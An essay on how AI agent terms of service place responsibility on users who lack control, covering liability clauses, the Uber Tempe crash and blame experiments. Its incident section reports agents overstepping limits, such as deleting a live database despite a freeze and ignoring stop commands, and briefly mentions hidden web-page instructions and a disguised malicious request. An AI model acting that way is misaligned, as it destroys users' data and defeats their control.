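# Responsibility without control in the terms of service of AI agents

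## Who supplies an AI agent, who uses it, and what control means

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, rather than only producing text. Companies offer agents under terms of service, which are standard contracts that customers accept by signing up and can rarely negotiate. These terms usually put the risk of the agent's actions on the customer. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Clifford Chance, the supplier typically provides the software "as is", disclaims responsibility for its accuracy and reliability, and caps its own liability at the fees the customer paid. Consumer terms are much the same. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six made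 users solely responsible for the outputs while giving them no control over how the model works.

A chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer, but an agent may have deleted a folder or sent money before the user knows anything is wrong. The customer is then responsible for an action they had little means to notice or prevent. This raises the question of when it is fair and lawful to hold someone responsible for what they could not control.

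### The parties behind one task

Suppose a property management firm in England looks after two hundred flats. Its office manager tells an agent product to work through the repairs inbox, book contractors, pay their invoices and answer the tenants. The product's software sends this instruction, some emails and a list of available tools to a large language model on another company's computers. The model returns text, perhaps a request to book a plumber for flat 12. The software makes the booking and sends the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the inbox is empty. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes this loop and stresses that the model only returns text, which the software around it turns into action.

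Seven parties have a place in this one task.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The company that trained and runs the language model | How the model generally behaves, and when a new version replaces it |
| Framework author | The company or open-source project behind the software kit on which developers built the agent | The default ways of calling tools, requesting approval and keeping logs |
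| Product company | The company that sells the repairs agent | Which tools the agent has, and what the user sees on the screen |
| Connected services | The email host, the booking site and the bank | What an access key permits, and whether a payment is reversible |
| Employer | The property management firm | Whether to adopt the agent, and how much staff time goes into checking it |
| User | The office manager, acting for the firm | The wording of the task, and the reply to any approval request |
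| Third party | A tenant | Nothing |

The user is the person or firm that accepts the terms and sets the agent to work. In an office, the firm accepts the terms, but an employee who may never have read them gives the agent its instructions.

The first three parties are all suppliers, and one company can be all three. OpenAI, for instance, controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. Most product companies have less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. One of its case studies concerns HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every way a business will use its agent, and the business cannot look inside the model, so neither fully controls what the other contributes.

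### Six kinds of operational control

Operational control is the power to see, limit, approve, stop, undo or later inspect an agent's actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 publicly documented incidents, counting chatbots and voice assistants as agents of low autonomy. It concluded that a user's power to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depends on how the product is configured as well as on the model. The incidents include a failure of each type of control listed above except later inspection.

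Seeing means knowing what the agent is doing, has done and will do next. One user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent, to clean up a desktop. The user could not tell which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

Limiting means fixing in advance what the agent can do. The coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company's live database even though the company's founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. The founder gave that order in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues point out that such an instruction is not a real boundary, since it reaches the model through the same channel as every other request. A limit outside the model is firmer. For example, the property firm could connect the agent to a bank account that blocks any payment above £500.

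Approval means that an agent must wait for a person's consent before it takes a particular step. At a financial services firm, someone phrased a malicious request as routine administration, and an agent exported 45,000 customer records without having to wait for approval.

Stopping means halting work already under way. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, delete emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She had to get to her computer to kill the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

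Undoing an action means restoring the earlier state. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased an entire drive partition while clearing a single project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. An action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it, so someone has to make undoing possible before anything goes wrong.

Inspecting means finding out afterwards what the agent did and who approved it. A log may not show this. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines Cursor, a coding tool whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating the code it suggests. A user can leave that evaluation to Cursor's own automatic classifier, and the record looks the same as if a person had done it, so it doesn't show whether the user did what the terms require.

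Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four had none, although they ran autonomously, and some business platforms offered only a switch that stopped all agents at once. Ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions. These figures come from public documents, not tests, and products have changed since 2025. A documented stop button may also do less than the user expects. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and note that the button's value depends on what happens to the step in progress and to the steps just completed.

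### Having a control and being able to use it in time

A user can have all six controls and still have no real chance to prevent a loss. Sometimes the agent is simply too fast. In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the failure was visible but left no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect, and in 54 of those 60 the agent was working largely on its own. (The counts reflect what journalists and databases recorded, so they do not show how common the problem is.)

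Limited attention also makes it hard for users to oversee an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users bear almost all the burden of oversight, while the mechanisms they would need to do it well are "virtually absent". People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them, an effect known as approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also argue that long reliance on automation erodes the skills that good oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but early research on agents points to the same conclusions.

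Even an attentive user may see too little to catch an agent's mistake. Suppose the repairs agent asks for permission to close 14 reports as duplicates, and the office manager clicks yes. The tenant of flat 12 had reported a sagging ceiling, and the agent had wrongly matched this report with an older message about a dripping tap. A week later the ceiling falls and injures the tenant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. It recommends judging oversight by whether people detect errors, how long they take and how well they recover, because the presence of an approval button proves little.

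Some users give up control themselves. A firm that switches off approval requests to save time has a weaker complaint than a firm whose product never had them. But the two cases are hard to tell apart, because people buy agents to save work, and an agent that needs a person to check every step saves little of it.

### Liability, blame and the duty to explain

Three kinds of responsibility follow from the fallen ceiling, and they need not land on the same person.

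Legal liability is an obligation, enforceable in court, to compensate someone for a loss. The firm may well owe the tenant damages. Blame is other people's judgement that someone was at fault. It will probably fall on the office manager, whose click is in the log, even if no court orders the manager to pay anything. Liability can also exist without blame. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts applying strict product liability do not consider how careful the manufacturer was.

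The duty to explain is the obligation to account to a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a court for what happened. Clifford Chance warns that this duty falls on the business customer, who often has no contractual right to the agent's logs or to the supplier's help with an investigation. The property firm would have to justify a report's closure even though the product company may hold the only useful records.

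Burgess notes that it is tempting to look for a human scapegoat when an artificial system fails, and Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes such blame a "moral crumple zone". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports Fink's similar concern about legal liability, that the human overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent.

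### What four common clauses do when a loss occurs

Suppose on the same morning the agent also pays a forged roofing invoice for £40,000. The firm has paid the product company £600 in fees.

A user responsibility clause makes the customer responsible for what the agent does, so the firm cannot treat the payment as the product company's act, even if nobody at the firm saw the invoice. In a disclaimer, the supplier declines to promise quality or take responsibility for results. This makes a breach of contract hard to show, because the product company never promised that the agent would recognise a forgery.

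If a claim survives, the liability cap limits the supplier's damages to a fixed sum. If the cap equals the fees paid, the firm recovers at most £600, or 1.5 percent of its loss. It may recover even less, because many technology contracts also exclude certain categories of loss. Clifford Chance lists lost profits and lost data among them, which a faulty agent is especially likely to cause.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay the other's losses and legal costs if a third party sues. If the injured tenant sues the product company, the firm may have to pay the company's legal fees as well as the damages. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) finds indemnities of this kind in the terms of the coding tools Replit, Cursor and JetBrains. Suppliers sometimes indemnify their customers too, but usually only against narrow claims about intellectual property.

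### Why contract, tort and regulation can disagree

Contractual duties rest on consent, so a contract binds only the parties to it. Lawyers call this rule privity. The property firm can sign away its own claims against the product company, but not the tenant's, because the tenant never agreed to their contract.

The tenant's claim comes from tort, the part of private law that imposes duties on people whether or not they have a contract with each other. For England, the main guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement that a group of barristers and academics published in July 2026. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and reports that contract will generally settle who bears a loss within the supply chain, and that negligence is the main route where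 there is no contract. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, which arguably includes a repairs agent. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable, at least for uses it could not foresee.

Autonomy increases the supplier's exposure to liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that those who develop or deploy an AI system would be liable for harm from its autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A court can reduce an injured user's damages, though not to zero, because the user failed to intervene once errors appeared. A disclaimer, however, can leave the same user without a claim in contract.

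So the tenant might win against both the firm and the product company. The product company could then use the indemnity to recover its share from the firm. The terms of service cannot take away the tenant's claim, but they can determine who finally pays if the indemnity is valid and covers the case, and the firm has the money.

Public authorities also enforce regulatory duties, whatever the companies have agreed among themselves. Under the UK competition regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if someone else designed or provides it. If the agent had assured the tenant that a builder was on the way, the regulator would hold the firm responsible. The comparison with an employee does not hold in tort. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs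 without being at fault, but Whittaker explains that nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The tenant has to show that a human or a company did something wrong, or rely on strict product liability, which in England does not currently cover pure software.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no body of law yet divides responsibility among the whole chain of model supplier, framework author, connected services, business and human reviewer. Proposals for dividing it rest on different principles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. Under this rule, a contract that names the customer as owner of the system would not by itself make the customer responsible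 for layers it does not control.

Gabison and Xian discuss an older principle from the economics of law that places liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They doubt that this is the user, who may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent or to change the agent if they do. They also give the suppliers' reply that a supplier cannot anticipate how customers will use its product and does not want to carry a risk it cannot estimate. Both points apply to the fallen ceiling. At little cost, the firm could have kept safety reports out of the agent's inbox, and the product company could have displayed the full text of each report next to the approval button.

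Burgess places the final responsibility at the other end of the chain, arguing that end users are responsible for using the chain at all because they can always refuse the service. Nobody forced the firm to hand over its inbox, but the tenant had no such choice. The firm's decision was a single yes or no, perhaps months earlier, and it gave the office manager no way of knowing which of the 14 reports was about a ceiling.

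## The Uber crash in Tempe and the moral crumple zone

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The crash predates today's AI agents, but few cases show in such detail how a person came to be held responsible for a system that others had designed. The car recorded what its sensors detected, and a camera filmed Vasquez.

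### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives this sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | |
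| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Places her fully in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. It had detected her in good time, but the software discarded its record of where she had been each time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. The software also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

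Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited, without alerting the driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After the delay, it would brake hard only if braking within a preset limit could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

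The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also stopped in time or slowed sharply. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, set which system had priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

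Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, with a tablet for the notes. This staffing change allowed Uber to run more cars.

### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

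The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails.

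Prosecutors declined to charge Uber with a crime, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyer argued at the hearing that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

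Uber paid the family, and Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Companies that provide AI agents go further in their terms of service, where they try to make the user bear the financial loss as well.

### Elish's argument

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can do the same for a technology, taking the blame so that the system still appears sound. She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and software, while responsibility stays with whoever is closest to the accident. She developed the idea from two earlier disasters.

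In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission partly did too, concluding that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. But managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that clogged and set off the accident, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

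Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. American reporters stressed that the pilots had lost "cognitive control", and mentioned further down in their stories that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had not yet replaced the sensors on this plane.

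Regulations written long before the crash also steer blame towards pilots. Under US regulations the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

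Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software, which had clearly failed to work as designed. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news breaks immediately and the system has worked as designed. This is a problem for users of AI agents sold "as is", because the vendors make few promises about performance that the agents could fail to meet.

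### Control as a condition of blame

Elish's complaint depends on the control condition, an old principle in moral philosophy that people deserve blame only for what was sufficiently under their control. Philosophers usually add that the person must have known, or been able to know, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not deserve blame for the crash, but one who ignored a warning light for a month does, because the loss of control resulted from an earlier choice.

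In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this principle is hard to apply to machines that learn. The rules such a machine follows change with experience, so the manufacturer does not fix them and the operator cannot predict them. For some harms, then, nobody would have enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought that society must either accept such gaps or stop using the machines that cause them.

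People sometimes fill a responsibility gap by blaming someone who does not meet the control condition, which makes that person a moral crumple zone. But a moral crumple zone can also appear where there is no gap, and Tempe is closer to that case. Identifiable people at Uber decided to delay the braking, switch off Volvo's system and send drivers out alone, but their decisions did not receive as much attention as the driver's.

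In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Being able to brake is therefore not enough for meaningful human control. Uber's car failed the tracking condition because a person crossing in the middle of the block is a reason to slow down, and the software could not treat that as one. Tracing was also weak, since Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and had given the safety manager's duties to a head of operations with no experience of safety management.

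Approval buttons do poorly on the same test. The office manager who approved closing the 14 repair reports had a veto, but the agent did not track the reason that mattered most, the danger to the tenant. Tracing is also doubtful, because the people who understand the agent well enough to expect such a mistake may never think of the tenant.

### How people divide blame in experiments

If Elish is right, we should expect people who hear about an accident to blame the human too much. The evidence is mixed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When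 a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve carmakers.

Studies of AI agents partly suggest the opposite. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story in which an AI system causes losses by hacking bank accounts. The versions differed in who had chosen what. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

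| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The middle row is closest to the case of an ordinary user whose agent does something unexpected. People blamed that user much less than the agent, but a score of 50 is still substantial blame. Another experiment reversed the roles. An AI asked a human to make money, and the human chose to hack the accounts. That human scored 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice.

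Carro and Lagnado also found that the user's blame depends on who else the story describes. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's score in the middle version fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's score, even though this user had left the system unsupervised. The method did not force these drops, because participants could have given everyone a high score. The results suggest that early news stories, which seldom describe the suppliers, may lead readers to blame users more than a full account would. Elish's theory is about those news stories, but the experiments did not reproduce them, because participants read clear summaries of who did what.

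An AI cannot pay damages, so in a lawsuit its share of the blame has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that share goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

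In the first round, 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data and would not separately blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". In the second round, which left out the AI, jurors often assigned the company less of the fault. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror had first given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. In the second round, the same juror gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45.

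How common such shifts are depends on where one thinks the AI's share of fault should go. If the company should absorb all of it, some of it went to someone else in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. But a juror who scales up everyone else's share proportionally does not unfairly single out the user. Measured against proportional scaling, fault shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. Those 26 are about 7 percent of all the valid judgments in the study, most of which had given the AI no fault. The effect is real but modest, though the study cannot detect a juror who blamed the user too much from the start.

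### How much of the blame Vasquez earned

Vasquez fits Elish's description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island or the pilots of Flight 447, who had misleading information as they tried to save the plant and the plane. Vasquez was not watching the road, although she had a clear view of it, working brakes and probably enough time to react. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final findings, when it was still uncertain whether Vasquez had been watching a show or the car's screen.

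The best defence of the driver is that people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB accepts that her long distraction was typical of automation complacency. Complacency helps explain why a driver's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a show from before the car left the garage until after the crash. Company policy forbade using a phone, and she was responsible for a heavy vehicle on a public road.

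Uber's share of the blame is greater because it knew that its drivers were looking away. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely reviewed the footage, and during the same period it stopped putting a second employee in the car. An attentive driver or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the death. Vasquez deserved serious blame for her own part, but she became a moral crumple zone because she was the only one held criminally responsible.

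By contrast, under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

### Users who choose to delegate

Vasquez was an employee doing a job that Uber had designed. An agent company's customers have more freedom. They decide whether to use the agent, choose which accounts to connect, and keep the time or money it saves. People publicly blamed the founder of PocketOS on similar grounds after an agent deleted the company's database in April 2026. This criticism has some merit, because people who take a risk for their own benefit have a weaker claim to pass the loss to others and, as Burgess argues, the customer chose to use the service.

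That decision makes the user blameworthy for only some failures, though. Drunk drivers deserve blame for crashes they could no longer avoid, because anyone who drinks before driving can foresee a crash. By the same reasoning, a user who gives an agent the password to a live database is to blame for the kinds of failure a sensible person would expect, but not for those that only the supplier had reason to anticipate. The supplier also profits from the delegation, and it sees failures across all its customers, while each user sees only their own.

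Benefiting from an agent is also a better reason to make someone pay for the harm it causes than to blame them for it. A firm that saves wages by using an agent can fairly be asked to compensate a tenant whom the agent harms, even if no one at the firm was careless. But the office manager who approves the agent's actions may not have chosen it, and may have more to approve without benefiting from it. The manager is therefore much more like Vasquez than the firm is.

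### Responsibility assigned in advance

Elish writes about public blame and says that legal liability is outside the scope of her article, so applying her idea to terms of service requires an argument. In a moral crumple zone, people mistakenly credit the operator with control that the operator did not have. A contract can assign losses without making any claim about control. Insurers pay for fires they could not have prevented, and few people think this unjust, because the insurers agreed to the risk, charged for it and spread it over many customers.

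A clause that makes the user responsible for an agent's mistakes could be fair in the same way. The user would have to understand the risk, pay a lower price for taking it, and be able to insure against it or absorb the loss. A large company negotiating with a supplier may meet all of these conditions. A consumer who accepts standard terms will rarely meet any, and then the comparison with insurance supports making the supplier bear the loss, because the supplier is usually better placed to spread it.

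Some clauses assign fault as well as losses. If the terms require the user to check everything an agent does, any error that gets through is also a failure to check. The aviation rules similarly give the pilot final responsibility and treat the autopilot as sound as long as it hands over in time. Elish reports a similar proposal from Tesla in 2015, in which drivers would approve each automated lane change with the turn signal. Both arrangements assign responsibility before any accident and do not depend on a misleading headline. A duty to review is reasonable if a person can keep up with the speed and volume of the agent's work. If not, the clause creates, by design, the mismatch between control and responsibility that Elish describes.

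Public blame and contractual liability can also reinforce each other. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If a user has agreed to a clause that makes them solely responsible for an agent, and the public then blames them for trusting the agent, they may never ask a lawyer whether the clause is valid.

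## Consumer terms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and X

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone in the United States who uses Claude through a personal account accepts responsibility for everything the agent does. The terms took effect on 8 October 2025 and still applied in July 2026. They cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the use of the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork through those plans. Claude Cowork deleted 15 years of family photographs, and under these terms their owner would be responsible for the deletion.

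### Anthropic's terms clause by clause

The terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, such as "software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Users are responsible for "all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". A user is therefore responsible for every action, even one they didn't ask for, but only for the inputs they submit.

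If an agent obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page, the user could argue that they are not responsible because the result was not based on their own inputs and so does not meet the definition of an "Action". However, another clause makes users responsible for all activity under their account, so this argument may not help them much.

Anthropic also warns that actions may not "operate as you intended", and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This advice suits a chatbot's answers better than an agent's actions. A user can check an action beforehand only if the agent stops to ask, and the terms do not promise that it will.

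The liability section says that use of the service and its actions is "solely at your own risk". Anthropic provides both "as is" and excludes liability for all damages, including direct and foreseeable ones. A further clause caps its total liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Since the exclusion covers all damages, the cap matters only where the law does not allow the exclusion.

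The user must indemnify Anthropic, with no cap on the amount. Suppose Claude is sorting a user's email and sends a neighbour's medical details to everyone on the street, and the neighbour sues Anthropic. The user would have to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees, because the claim arose from the user's use of the service.

The indemnity also covers any actual or alleged breach of the terms, which are broad. They forbid users from relying on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities. They also include Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 12 November and has guidelines on agentic use. Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it added examples because Claude now does "longer, more independent work". Users promise that the actions they direct Claude to take will not violate this policy, which is harder to ensure as Claude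 works more independently.

### What changed when Claude began to act

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), in force from February of that year, did not mention actions. Users were responsible for the prompts they submitted and used the outputs at their own risk. Anthropic later added "Actions" to the responsibility clause, the warnings, the disclaimer, the exclusion of damages, the cap and the indemnity. It did not change the amounts, so the $100 minimum that applied to a service that produced text in 2024 now applies to one that can delete all the files in a folder.

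### What the cap leaves with the user

Suppose a woman buying a house asks Claude to pay the $30,000 deposit. A fraudster has emailed her false account details, Claude uses them, and the money is lost. She has paid $20 a month for at least six months, so the cap is 6 × $20 = $120. Even if she wins her claim, she bears $29,880 of the loss.

After three months, a customer would have paid only $60, so her cap would be the $100 minimum instead of $120. Users on the free plan have the same $100 cap. The cap applies to all of a user's claims combined, so a second loss does not raise it.

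Anthropic's disclaimer, exclusion and cap apply only "to the fullest extent permissible under applicable law", so a court might award the homebuyer more than $120. The terms add that some jurisdictions forbid such limits, without saying which, so she would need a lawyer to find out whether the cap is valid where she lives. The responsibility clause and the indemnity do not include that wording, but mandatory law overrides them too.

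European users get a clearer statement of their rights. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic accepts that nothing limits its liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by its negligence. It also recognises the user's legal right to a service of satisfactory quality. An older UK edition went further and accepted responsibility for foreseeable losses from Anthropic's negligence, though it capped liability at six months' fees or £100. EU law also allows courts to strike out unfair standard terms. But the European edition still makes users responsible for "all Actions".

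### OpenAI and the duty to oversee

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals in the United States, are milder in some respects. The cap is 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and only businesses have to indemnify the company. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not exclude direct damages altogether, but it does exclude indirect and similar losses, including lost profits and lost data. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). After a year's subscription, the homebuyer could recover up to $240, which would leave her with $29,760 of the loss.

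OpenAI's rules on agents are in its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November and which prevail if the two documents conflict. The rules cover "dots", its always-on agents. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots.

Users are responsible for what dots do and share on their behalf. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If a dot buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction, must monitor the account, and must promptly raise any error with the bank or payment provider.

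Requiring users to check more carefully as the stakes rise is more reasonable than requiring them to check everything. But nobody tells users in advance how much oversight is enough, and almost any amount will seem too little after a $30,000 loss.

OpenAI does give users real controls. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent may do on its own, can review its work, and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before the agent acts. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, need the user's approval. A similar approval step might have saved the homebuyer if she had looked at the account number.

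But these controls are product features that the contract doesn't promise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "You're always in control", but OpenAI provides the service "as is" under its Terms of Use, which it describes as the entire agreement. A subscriber whose pause button failed would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a contractual promise.

### Google, Microsoft, xAI and X

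Loyal Agents, a project that aims to make agents owe their users duties of loyalty and care, reviewed the consumer terms of four services in April 2026. The liability caps in those terms differ little.

| Service | Date of the terms | The supplier owes at most the greater of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | October 2025 | Six months' fees and $100 |
| ChatGPT | January 2026 | Twelve months' fees and $100 |
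| Gemini | May 2024 | Twelve months' fees and $200 |
| Grok | April 2026 | Fees paid and $100 |

Google's general terms of service, which are older than most agents, make users responsible for activity on their accounts. xAI's terms make use of its chatbot, Grok, at the user's sole risk. They also prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect someone's safety, legal rights or wellbeing, so a user who lets Grok make such a decision breaches the contract even if no harm results.

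Pandit and colleagues found the same division of responsibility in Microsoft's Copilot terms for EU consumers, which make users liable for inputs and outputs and Microsoft for neither. The contract took some effort to find because the link to it led to a marketing page, which the researchers confirmed on several devices and browsers.

Under changes that took effect on 9 October, the social network X makes users expressly responsible for their use of "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) presents this as better reflecting users' responsibilities, and also summarises changes to how users can sue.

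The limits on how users can sue may matter as much as the cap on damages. Where the law permits, X users give up jury trials and class actions. OpenAI sends most disputes to individual arbitration, although users can opt out within 30 days or go to a small claims court. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240. Thousands of users could share the cost in a class action, but these terms rule that out. As a result, courts will probably have few chances to decide whether the caps are valid.

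### What the surveys of terms measured

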